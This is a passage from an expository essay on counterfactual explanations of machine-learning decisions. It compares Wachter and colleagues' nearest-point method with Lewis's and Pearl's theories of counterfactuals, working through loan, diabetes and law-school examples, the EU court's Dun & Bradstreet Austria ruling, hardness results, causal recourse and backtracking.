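This is a weighted form of Manhattan distance, named for adding up the distance along each street instead of cutting across the blocks. It tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation shorter and easier to follow. With this distance, the fifth student's grade average stays at 2.7 and the exam score rises to 34.9.

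A score of 34.9 is possible, but it is a large change from the student's real score of 18.3. The "nearest" point only has to be closer than the alternatives, so it can still be far away. The search also didn't always find the nearest point. When race could take any value, the program gave the same student an exam score of 35.8 and a race of 0.1. Both values are further from the student's real data than a score of 34.9 and an unchanged race of 0, and the grade average was no closer.

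Wachter and colleagues also tried the weighted distance on a classifier that predicts the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features. This time they kept every feature within the range found in the data. The explanations typically changed only a few features. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. The target was 0.5, so the search presumably stopped once the score was close enough.

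### Three nearest points for one applicant

The weights come from other people's data, so they can change an explanation even when the applicant and the bank's rule stay the same. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their account balance is at least 225, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75 and a balance of 25 scores 75 + 125 = 200, which is 25 too low. Raising the salary by 25 or the balance by 5 would be enough.

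| Distance function | Distance if salary rises by 25 | Distance if balance rises by 5 | Nearest approved point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, typical deviations of 25 for salary and 10 for balance | 25 ÷ 25 = 1 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | Balance rises by 5 |
| Weighted, typical deviations of 25 for salary and 4 for balance | 25 ÷ 25 = 1 | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 | Salary rises by 25 |
| Plain Euclidean | 25 | 5 | Salary rises by 0.96 and balance by 4.81 |

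The plain Euclidean distance to the last of these points is about 4.90, slightly less than the 5 for changing the balance alone. With the weighted distance, a mixture of the two changes is never nearer than the better single change. In the first case, adding 12.5 to the salary and 2.5 to the balance gives a distance of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, more than for changing only the balance. If the typical deviation for balances were exactly 5, both single changes would have a distance of 1, and so would every mixture of them. The applicant would then have infinitely many nearest alternatives, instead of the two in the Bizet and Verdi example.

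The only difference between the first two cases is how much other customers' balances vary. This makes some sense, because an extra $5,000 stands out more among customers with similar balances. But how much people differ doesn't show how much any one of them can change. Customers' ages vary a great deal, yet nobody can become ten years younger to get a loan. An applicant with no prospect of a raise may still be able to borrow $5,000 from a relative, whatever the typical deviations are.

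### Surgeries and miracles

Wachter and colleagues described their approach as "more similar to Pearl's 'mini-surgeries' than Lewis' 'miracles.'" The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a situation with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes. An intervention, or surgery, cuts one variable off from its usual causes and sets it to a chosen value.

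The loan calculation likewise sets the applicant's income to £45,000 without specifying how they came to earn it. In Lewis's nearest world, a small miracle would probably have led to the higher income, perhaps by making an employer a little more generous, and the usual laws would have governed what followed. Surgery in Pearl's models would also change whatever depends on income, but the loan calculation leaves the applicant's other features unchanged.

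They used their own weighted distance, "a sensible first choice" to be refined for each task, rather than Lewis's ranking or any other measure from philosophy. They noted that philosophers had long debated such measures without reaching a consensus, and left the question to later research.

They also doubted that the single nearest alternative is always the most useful. They thought it would often be more informative to give people several different alternatives that are all fairly near. The choice might depend on the person's abilities, how easily the features can change, and what the law requires the company to disclose.

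It was reasonable to leave the measure open in a first paper, but Lewis's way of choosing one won't work here. He could look for a measure that made Fine's sentence about Nixon true. Under the bank's rule, the applicant would have got the loan with $25,000 more in salary, and would also have got it with $5,000 more in the bank. Both statements are true, and the distance function only determines which one the applicant is given. Whether that is the right one depends on what the explanation is for.

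### Understanding, contesting and trying again

Wachter and colleagues proposed that an explanation should help the person affected to understand why the program reached its decision, to contest the decision, and to see what they could change to get a better result in future. Freiesleben notes that one explanation may not be able to do all three.

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which data to check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. But a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person and, as Wachter and colleagues pointed out, doesn't have to say which ones most influenced the decision. A counterfactual explanation would identify at least one of those influential items.

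This aim was also part of why they let each feature change separately, since a typing error in someone's salary doesn't change the recorded balance. But if the applicant's salary is recorded wrongly and the nearest approved point differs only in the balance, the explanation directs attention to the balance instead of the salary. This is a good argument for giving several explanations.

An applicant who wants to try again needs a change they can make, and the bank must still be using the same rule when they come back. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could agree by contract to give the better result to anyone who met the stated conditions within a certain time. The applicant could then save the $5,000 by the deadline without worrying that the rule had changed.

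They also expected counterfactual explanations to protect trade secrets better than full disclosure would, as long as companies had to provide only a reasonable number of them. For a simple rule, that number would have to be very low. Suppose the applicant learns that either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank would have been just enough. If the applicant guesses that the bank adds up its two features with fixed weights, they can work out the entire rule.

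In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell did not think that the GDPR gave people a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding. They read the binding articles as requiring only general information about how a system works. They therefore proposed that companies go beyond the law and give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asked, whether or not the decision was favourable and whether or not a human had taken part in it.

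### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the law differently. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good.

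An Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. A second court, in Vienna, had to decide what the company must now tell her. An expert advised that she needed the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. She also needed a list of other scores so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked the EU court what the GDPR required.

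The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court also suggested something very like a counterfactual explanation. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

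This passage describes counterfactual explanations as one option a national court could accept, and does not make them compulsory. It also does not mention a smallest change or a way of measuring one. A company might comply by naming the nearest alternative or by providing a table of the results for several different incomes. The right is also narrower than the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, because it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that significantly affect the person.

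The nearest alternative might not be enough by itself, because the judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. If the bank told the applicant only that $5,000 more in their account would have secured the loan, they would not learn that it had also considered their salary. Before the court ruled, its Advocate General, Richard de la Tour (2024), recommended in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that companies describe their criteria and how they weight them. The applicant would then learn that the bank considered their salary, and that each extra dollar in their account counts five times as much as a dollar of pay.

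## A classifier with three features and whether its explanation is a Lewis counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues' formula looks quite different from Lewis's rule, but a very small classifier lets us compare the two exactly. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses one with three features, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 0, 0), for which the output is 0.

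To give the letters a meaning, suppose a bank lends to anyone who has both a job and savings, and to anyone who has a guarantor. The applicant has a job but no savings and no guarantor, so the bank refuses. There are only eight possible applicants.

| Job (x1) | Savings (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Changes from the actual applicant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
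| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Three inputs are one change away from the applicant's. Removing the job does not change the answer, but adding either savings or a guarantor changes it to 1. The two inputs with one of these added are also the nearest in which the applicant has savings or a guarantor, so by Lewis's rule it is true that if x2 or x3 had been 1, the answer would have been 1.

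The bank refuses an applicant with savings but no job and no guarantor, (0, 1, 0), who satisfies the antecedent, so a strict conditional would be false. Lewis's conditional is true only because that applicant is two changes away and nearer inputs satisfy the antecedent.

In this example too, as in the one about the Olympic athlete, each added condition reverses the outcome. If the applicant had had savings, the bank would have approved the loan. If they had had savings but no job, it would have refused. If they had had savings, no job and a guarantor, it would have approved. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives a similar series. With an income of €100,000, the applicant would have got the loan. With that income and a conviction for serious financial fraud, they would not have got it. If a court had then overturned the conviction and the applicant had received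 a medal, they would have got it. Russell also co-wrote the 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations.

### Counting changes

The table measures nearness by the number of features that differ, known as the Hamming distance. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses this distance to define a conditional. The conditional is true if the consequent holds for every input that satisfies the antecedent and differs from the actual input in as few features as possible. In the loan example, there are two such inputs, one where the applicant gains only savings and one where the applicant gains only a guarantor, and the bank approves both.

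Keeping as many features as possible means changing as few as possible, so the definition amounts to Lewis's rule that C must hold in all the nearest A-worlds. Liu and Lorini add that their conditional meets all the conditions of VC, the logic that Lewis preferred for counterfactuals. The main conditions are easy to check. VC requires that any two worlds be comparable in nearness, and whole numbers always are. It also requires that every world be nearer to itself than any other world is. An input differs from itself in no features and from every other input in at least one. (This condition can fail if the count leaves out a feature. If only savings and guarantors counted, an applicant who differed only in having no job would be at distance 0.)

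Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues (2023) proved in *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance* that measuring nearness by counting changes adds no principles to VC, as long as there are infinitely many features to count. Any statement that can be true under some ordering of worlds that VC allows can also be true when nearness is a count of changes.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because the logic doesn't determine which worlds are near. Lewis's ranking of miracles and matching facts satisfies it, and so does a count of ticks on a loan form. A count also can't reproduce every ordering that VC allows. Suppose Q is nearer to P than R is, R is nearer to Q than P is, and P is nearer to R than Q is. Lewis can accept this, because each world has its own spheres. But if distances are the same in both directions, the distance PQ must be less than PR, PR less than RQ, and RQ less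 than PQ, which is impossible. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues avoid such circles by using several copies of the same world.

The classifier's conditional therefore has the right logic, but it has a much cruder measure of similarity than Lewis's.

### Starting from the answer

Lewis's rule starts from an antecedent. To work out what would have happened if the applicant had had savings, we look at the nearest worlds where the applicant has them. An explanation program starts from the consequent, which here is the bank's approval. It searches for the nearest input that the bank approves and presents the features of that input as the antecedent. Mr Jones's family had the same kind of task when they started from the thought that he might have survived and looked for something to change.

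Taken literally, the search answers the different question of what the applicant would have been like if the bank had approved the loan. The applicant has a job in both of the nearest approved inputs, so if the bank had approved the loan, the applicant would have had a job. But it is false that if the applicant had had a job, the bank would have approved the loan, because the applicant does have a job and the bank refused. To be useful, the program has to report how the approved inputs differ from the actual one, rather than everything the approved inputs have in common.

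Reasoning from a different answer back to different inputs is also a kind of backtracking. Lewis would normally keep the applicant's savings as they were and suppose that a small miracle in the bank's computer led to an approval. The classifier's eight worlds include no such miracles. Each combination of features has one answer, so the answer can't change unless the features do.

The resulting explanation is true even though the program searched backward for it. Once the program has found (1, 1, 0), the bank can say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a job, savings and no guarantor. Only one of the eight inputs fits that antecedent, so it is the nearest on any measure, and whether the conditional is true depends only on the classifier. The classifier approves five of the eight inputs, so five conditionals of this kind are true. As with the salary and the bank balance,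 the distance function only selects which to report. The closest equivalent in Lewis's work is comparative possibility, which ranks suppositions by how near their nearest worlds are.

Nearness affects truth again when the bank leaves something out. "If you had had savings, we would have approved the loan" doesn't mention the job, and it is true only if we can ignore people who have savings but no job. Ignatiev and colleagues also leave something out when they derive their conditional. Their full antecedent says that the applicant has a job, savings and no guarantor, or else a job, a guarantor and no savings. Every such applicant is approved, so the conditional is true however one measures distance. They then drop everything that matches the actual applicant, leaving "savings or a guarantor". An applicant at (0, 1, 0) satisfies this shorter antecedent but is refused, so the conditional's truth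 now depends on nearness. The shortening keeps the conditional true when distance is the number of features changed, because an input with only the listed changes is always nearer than one with those changes plus others.

### Ties and missing nearest points

Adding savings and adding a guarantor tie for nearest, and the bank approves in both cases. But tied inputs can get different answers. Suppose someone asks what the bank would have done if exactly one of the applicant's features had been different. It would have refused without the job but approved with savings or a guarantor. On Lewis's rule, it is then false that the bank would have approved and also false that it would have refused, as with Bizet and Verdi. Liu and Lorini apply this idea to a classifier that abstains on some inputs. It can classify such an input the way it classifies the nearest inputs it doesn't abstain on, but only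 if those all get the same answer.

Some researchers compare sets of changes by inclusion instead of counting them, as *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) describes. One world is then further away than another only if it requires all the same changes and more. Adding savings and adding a guarantor no longer tie, because they can't be compared. Lewis's original theory doesn't allow for worlds that can't be compared, so this approach needs a more general version of it. The choice of measure can also affect the explanation. Inclusion keeps all of Martens and Provost's minimal sets of words, whereas counting keeps only those with the fewest words.

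Lewis's worry about people over 7 feet tall can't arise when distance is a count, because any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. It can arise when distance depends on the size of a change. If a bank lends to everyone who earns more than £45,000, and income can take any value, there is no lowest approved income and therefore no nearest approved applicant. Lewis's general clause still makes it true that the bank would have lent to an applicant if they had earned more than £45,000. The problem is minor when explaining a loan decision, because incomes come in whole pennies and computers store numbers with limited precision, so there is always a smallest sufficient change, even if a search doesn't find it.

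Counting has a more serious drawback with features like income. Every income above £45,000 is one change away, so £45,001 ties with £1 million. An applicant can learn from the count that income was the obstacle, but not how much more they needed.

### Thousands of nearest worlds

An explanation usually gives one input that changes the answer, while Lewis's rule considers all the nearest such inputs. The loan example has only two, but real classifiers can have far more. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list them all for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, which add up the results of many short series of questions about an input. These questions divide each numerical feature into a limited number of ranges, so a program can list the alternatives range by range.

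The program had five minutes for each prediction and ran out of time in 428 cases. In the others, it found between 1 and 17,697 nearest alternatives, with a median of 19. An antecedent that joined 17,697 alternatives with "or" would satisfy Lewis's rule but would be too long for any applicant to use.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose "conjunctive counterfactual explanations". Each lists the features to change and the features to keep as they are, which are called the "support". It also includes a "witness", which is one input with those changes that gets the new answer. For the loan, one such explanation is that if the applicant gets savings and keeps the job, the bank will approve the loan whether or not there is a guarantor. Another, with an empty support, is that if the applicant gets a guarantor, the bank will approve the loan whatever the other two features are.

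A program can find one without a distance function. It starts by letting every feature change, then goes through them one at a time, fixing each at its actual value if some approved input would still be possible. The features it can't fix are the ones to change, and the last approved input it found is the witness. The program then goes through the unchanged features and frees each one if all the remaining inputs would still be approved. The features it can't free form the support.

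The result holds for every input that fits the description, near or far, so it is a strict conditional. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't Lewis's conditional. The result resembles what Goodman was looking for, because the support lists the background facts on which it depends, like the dryness of Goodman's match. Goodman couldn't draw up such a list without relying on another counterfactual, but the program can, because it has the bank's complete rule and works on the assumption that getting savings leaves the applicant's job unchanged.

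On the tree ensembles, the program found a conjunctive explanation for every prediction, in about two seconds on average. On average, an explanation changed two features, kept eight, and left 58% of the features free to take any value. The guarantee was much narrower for small neural networks trained on the same data. The networks' explanations also changed about two features, but had to keep about 21 fixed. In 22% of cases they covered only the witness, although choosing a better witness reduced this to 12%.

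The researchers also tested a version of Wachter and colleagues' method. On the tree ensembles, it found an input with a different answer in 92% of cases, but changed about 21 features on average. The comparison is slightly unfair because the method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. This version also aimed for a predicted probability of 1, which could push the input well past the decision boundary.

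An explanation presented as the "closest possible world" may not describe the closest one. For each input that the method found, the researchers worked out a minimal set of features that was enough to guarantee the new answer. In 99% of the tree cases and 83% of the neural network cases, this set left out at least one feature that the method had changed. Undoing that change would have given the same answer at a smaller distance, even on the method's own measure. For DiCE, a popular program that searches for varied explanations, the corresponding figures were only 23% and 9%.

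### What a method can promise

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine properties of explanation methods as axioms and prove that no method can satisfy some combinations of them. For example, no method can always produce an explanation, mention only new feature values, and guarantee that those values change the answer whatever values the other features have.

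A classifier with two features shows why. Suppose it outputs 1 only when exactly one feature is 1, so the input (0, 0) gets 0. The only new value for either feature is 1. Setting one feature to 1 doesn't guarantee a different output, because the other could also be 1, and (1, 1) gets 0. Setting both to 1 fails for the same reason. Conjunctive explanations avoid the problem by including old values too, as in "change the first feature to 1 and keep the second at 0".

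The axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual, and Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type. They illustrate this type with a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing. So if the first friend had liked skiing, the classifier would have suggested the mountains. But liking skiing doesn't always rule out the cinema, because the classifier suggests the cinema for skiers on mild days. Hot weather always rules it out, because the classifier suggests the beach on every hot day.

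Amgoud and Cooper also put "Lewisian counterfactuals" in the least demanding group, but they define these as any inputs within a fixed distance that change the classifier's answer. Lewis set no limit on how far away the nearest worlds could be, and he required the consequent to hold in all of them. Their definition is closer to the idea that computer scientists borrowed than to Lewis's own.

Checking that a change works is also much easier than checking that it is the smallest. The bank can find out whether savings would secure the loan by running its classifier once, but it may have to rule out an enormous number of alternatives to find out whether a smaller change would do. Amgoud and Cooper prove that, when the classifier is a logical formula, no efficient method can always determine whether a smaller change would work unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would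 mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results for particular classifiers. Finding the nearest alternative is efficient for a single decision tree but, on the same assumption about P and NP, not for ensembles of trees or common kinds of neural network. The distance function can also matter. One type of classifier gives each input the class of the most similar past cases. When its features are continuous, the search is efficient with Euclidean distance but not with Manhattan distance, which Wachter and colleagues preferred.

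Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. For several kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features, Artelt and colleagues prove that, again unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' sum within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. These results concern the worst cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Much less is known about continuous features. Artelt and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable to look for a counterfactual that is good enough to be useful instead of the closest one. Lewis didn't face this problem because his rule defines when a conditional is true and doesn't have to provide a way of finding out.

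### One way to get the loan

Someone who only wants advice may not need the nearest alternative, let alone all of them. If savings would be enough, the applicant can start saving without knowing about the guarantor or thousands of other possibilities. The bank can check the advice by running the classifier once.

The advice can also be a true counterfactual by Lewis's rule. Liu and Lorini prove this for yes-or-no features whenever a set of changes would reverse the decision and no smaller part of that set would. It is then true that if those features had been different, the decision would have been different. Asher and colleagues prove a similar link between minimal changes and true conditionals. It therefore seems reasonable for advice to report a single input.

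The reply is weaker when the applicant wants to know whether the bank treated them fairly. Liu and Lorini imagine a bank that lends only to people who have a job and are either male or own their home. Alice has a job and rents a flat, so the bank refuses her. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owned her home, without revealing that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Asher and colleagues point out that a company can hide a bias in this way whenever more than one minimal change would reverse the decision. They argue that a fair explanation must include enough conditionals to expose any such bias. Listing all the nearest alternatives would be enough in Alice's case, because both are one change away, but it might not be if the change that exposed the bias were further away than the one the bank preferred to mention.

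An explanation that names a single input can also be incomplete as advice. Suppose the bank tells the first applicant only that savings would have secured the loan. The applicant saves for a year but loses their job in the meantime, and the bank refuses their new application, (0, 1, 0). The applicant would have learned from a conjunctive explanation that they also needed to keep the job.

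## Salary, savings and race, or what else changes when one feature changes

When one feature changes, others often change with it. The applicant had a salary of 75 and a bank balance of 25, both in thousands of dollars. The rule adds the salary to five times the balance, which gave a score of 200, and the applicant needed 225. If only the salary changes, it has to rise by 25. But people who earn more can usually save more. If every extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to the applicant's balance, a raise of 10 is enough, because it brings the salary to 85 and the balance to 28, and 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

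The example, including the savings, comes from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). "Recourse" means what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues argue that people can't learn how to reach the nearest approved point from the point alone, and that working this out requires knowing how the features affect one another.

### Three steps to a new balance

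The applicant's structural causal model has two equations, one for each variable:

salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background conditions, meaning everything outside the model that affects the two variables, such as the applicant's career or a gift from a grandparent. The equations work in only one direction, so a higher salary raises the balance, but a gift paid into the account doesn't raise the salary.

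Pearl's method for working out what would have happened to a particular person takes three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from the facts. U₁ is 75. The salary accounts for 22.5 of the balance, so U₂ is 2.5.
2. Intervene. Delete the equation for salary and write "salary = 85" in its place. Leave everything else alone, including U₂.
3. Recompute whatever depends on the change. The balance is now 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28.

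Without the inferred 2.5, the result would describe a typical person instead of this applicant. In the data that Karimi and colleagues generated for the example, U₂ averages zero, so people who earn 85 have an average balance of 25.5. Someone with those figures scores 212.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

Changing only the salary takes two interventions, one that sets the salary to 100 and one that holds the balance at 25, as if the applicant had to get rid of the extra savings. An applicant who simply got the raise of 25 would have a balance of 32.5 and a score of 262.5, far more than they needed.

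### The cheapest action and the nearest point

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest set of interventions that would lead to approval. They count the cost of what the person does, and whatever follows from it is free. The result can differ from the nearest approved point. Take the weighted distance from the earlier loan example, with typical deviations of 25 for salary and 10 for balance. The point with a salary of 85 and a balance of 28 is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 away from the applicant, while the point with an unchanged salary and a balance of 30 is only 0.5 away. But the applicant can reach the first point by acting on the salary alone, which costs 0.4. (This still measures only the size of a raise, not how hard it is to get one.)

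They also tried the method on a German dataset of credit applications. A classifier had labelled a 32-year-old man a risky customer when he applied for $1,938 over 24 months. When the method treated his features as independent, the easiest recommendation was to wait until he was 38. When it used causal equations, he could apply a year later for $800 less, because the smaller loan also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 people with unfavourable results, the recommendations that ignored causes required 39% more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another.

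The causal method was bound to do at least as well in this comparison, because it picks the least demanding of all the allowed actions, including any that the other method would recommend. How much effort it saves depends on equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data by linear regression, after deciding which features caused which. Nobody tested the advice on real applicants.

Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, a farming team chooses where to plant rice, and a classifier predicts the yield from features such as altitude and temperature. An explanation might recommend higher ground. But if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, the cooler air could cancel the benefit. They prove that changing the features an explanation lists will generally lead to the point it describes only if those features don't affect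 the others.

The score also depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5 and borrows 2.5 from a relative. If the loan is added to their usual savings, the balance is 26.5 + 2.5 = 29 and the score is exactly 225. Pearl's kind of intervention instead fixes the balance at 27.5 and cuts its connection with salary, so the score is 217.5. Karimi and colleagues recommend the additive version for cases like this, since it would be foolish to advise people to stop saving. Some features, such as a credit score, allow neither kind of intervention because nobody can change them directly, although a credit score may improve when someone pays off a debt.

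All this depends on the causal model, and Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the true one. If the applicant in fact saved only 20 cents of each extra dollar, a raise of 10 would bring the score to 220, and the bank would refuse again. The older advice, a raise of 25, would still work. But if the better job meant moving to an expensive city, and the balance fell by 10 cents for each extra dollar, even a raise of 25 would bring the score to only 212.5.

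The model also leaves out time. If the applicant put aside 30% of a $75,000 salary, they would save the missing $5,000 in less than three months without a raise. Karimi and others later took a probabilistic approach in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), and researchers are still working out how to compare such methods, as in *RecourseBench* (2026). Until a bank knows its customers' causal equations fairly well, it would be safer to present a raise of 10 as an estimate than as a guarantee.

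### Interventions and small miracles

Pearl thought that his "principled minisurgeries" should replace Lewis's "elusive 'miracles'", in a passage that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers quote in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022). Whether a miracle makes the employer more generous or an intervention directly sets the salary, earlier events stay as they were and the savings then grow as usual. Pearl even argued that the two accounts are essentially equivalent, with the nearest world being the one that needs the fewest interventions.

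One difference between Lewis's miracle and an intervention is that the miracle happens shortly before the supposed change and can have other effects. If the miracle puts an employer in a generous mood, the employer might raise the applicant's salary and also pay a bonus straight into the applicant's account. An intervention on the salary has no such side effects, because it sets the salary without any employer.

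Pearl also begins with equations that already state what causes what, which Lewis could not do without making his account of causation circular. This helps with the sealed lottery box that caused trouble for Lewis. In a structural causal model, each random device has its own background condition. We can infer from the facts that the second device drew ticket 17, but not what the third would have drawn. If an intervention sends the signal to the third device, there is no reason to expect 17 again, which seems right.

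On the other hand, Pearl's basic definition covers only antecedents that give variables particular values. "If Hájek had clicked his fingers at some time last year" doesn't name a time, so the second step has no particular value to set. Lewis's rule does cover this antecedent, but it implies, implausibly, that he would have clicked them at midnight. Pearl's definition therefore avoids some of the problems with Lewis's rule by covering fewer counterfactuals.

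Karimi and colleagues suggest calling explanations that ignore causes "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual". This seems too strict. Wachter and colleagues included the condition that all other variables stay the same, and under that condition the applicant would indeed have needed a salary of 100. The problem arises when the bank omits the condition and the applicant takes the statement about salary as advice.

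### Keeping the laws and changing the background

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the background conditions fix everything that happens, so an event could have been different only if something had broken the laws or the background conditions had been different. Lewis and Pearl chose the first option. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers give what they believe is the first general mathematical account of the second option, which produces backtracking.

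They illustrate the difference with an example of Pearl's. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene on him, perhaps by imagining that his rifle jammed, the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If instead we assume that the court, the captain and the riflemen all act as usual, the first rifleman must have held his fire because the captain gave no signal, and the captain must have given no signal because the court gave no order. The second rifleman would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

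Lewis rejected this option because it would make all of history depend on whether Nixon pressed a button. A small model largely avoids this problem because it contains only a few background conditions, but it may still allow several answers. Suppose the applicant's balance had been 30.

| How the balance comes to be 30 | Salary | U₂ | Bank's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the balance | 75 | 2.5, but no longer affects the balance | 225 |
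| Backtracking to U₂ only | 75 | 7.5 | 225 |
| Backtracking to the salary only | 91.7 | 2.5 | 241.7 |
| Backtracking to some of each | 83.3 | 5 | 233.3 |

To choose among the last three, von Kügelgen and colleagues need to know how likely each alternative set of background conditions is, given the actual set. One way is to make the probability fall as the distance from the actual conditions grows. This uses nearness again, but between background conditions instead of features or whole worlds. Another is to ignore the actual conditions and use only how common each condition is. The two can also be combined. Lucas and Kemp's sampling account does this in a simple way, by either keeping a background condition or drawing it again at random.

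Von Kügelgen and colleagues think it natural that the probability of moving from one set of conditions to another is the same in both directions. As a description of how people think, this would rule out the preference for downhill changes that Kahneman and Tversky described. A version that also accounts for how common each condition is would not be symmetric, so it would suit psychologists better.

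To explain a decision, the program starts from the approval and looks for the features that most probably accompanied it. A salary of 100 with a balance of 25 now looks unlikely, because it requires both a much higher salary and a drop in U₂ from 2.5 to −5. A salary of 85 with a balance of 28 requires only the higher salary. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) describes a method of this kind that looks for small changes in the background conditions without changing the causal equations.

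Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that interventions are right for advice, but suggest that backtracking may be better when people want to understand or contest a decision. Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. If two variables always have the same value, it gives the same results whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both, so it can't show which one someone should try to change.

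The suggestion about contesting a decision doesn't work for the simplest kind of complaint. Suppose a clerk typed 75 when the applicant's salary was 85. The recorded balance stays the same, so correcting the salary raises the score only to 85 + 125 = 210, and the bank still refuses. An applicant who had read that a salary of 85 would be enough would feel cheated.

Perhaps, then, what stays fixed should depend on the question. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a more general framework in which one can allow or forbid backtracking by choosing which variables to hold fixed. This fits the experiments in which adults backtracked more after thinking about what would have caused a different event.

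### A student's race as a number

In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the explanation for the third student changed race from black to white and raised the exam score. The network represented race as 0 for white and 1 for black. Before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to those two values, their program proposed −0.3 for this student.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that it may make no sense to change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. Their law-school example comes from work on fairness by Matt Kusner and colleagues, but they extend the argument to explanations. They imagine a woman called Nora, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. One explanation is that she would have got it if her income had been $60,000 instead of $40,000, and another is that she would have got it if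 she had not been Latina. To judge the second explanation, we need to know what it would be for Nora not to be Latina, which depends on what race is.

On one view, races are a small number of biological groups that differ in inherited features such as skin colour, and we could perhaps imagine Nora with different features and the same life. Kasirzadeh and Smart regard this view as scientifically outdated and politically harmful. Racial sceptics hold that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, for example, understands race partly in terms of people's place in a social hierarchy. If being Latina includes having a certain place in society, we can't change Nora's race and keep her place in society the same.

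They conclude that only the discredited biological view seems to allow the change the method needs. This argument is strongest when an explanation is about the person. It applies less directly to Kusner and colleagues, whose formula fixes the background conditions and recomputes whatever depends on race, such as exam scores. Wachter and colleagues' method, by contrast, leaves the other features unchanged.

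Kusner and colleagues had replied to similar doubts that researchers can experiment on how people perceive race, for instance by sending employers the same application under two different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race. That may be so, but an employer who replies to one name and not the other has still treated the two applications differently. The experiment shows the effect of a name, which is less than the effect of having lived as a member of another race.

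### Nora's address

Kasirzadeh and Smart's other argument is that whoever chooses how to order worlds by similarity makes a value judgement. The same counterfactual can be true under one order and false under another, and Lewis's ranking of miracles and matching facts doesn't explain how to compare social worlds.

Suppose the bank never records race but refuses everyone from one neighbourhood. Nora lives there because landlords elsewhere wouldn't rent to her Latina mother. If we imagine a white Nora at the same address, the bank still refuses her, so her race seems to make no difference. If we let the address change too, a white Nora probably lives somewhere else and gets the mortgage. Both calculations may be correct. To choose between them, we have to decide whether the bank should be held responsible for the effects of the landlords' refusals, and we can't decide that with a distance function.

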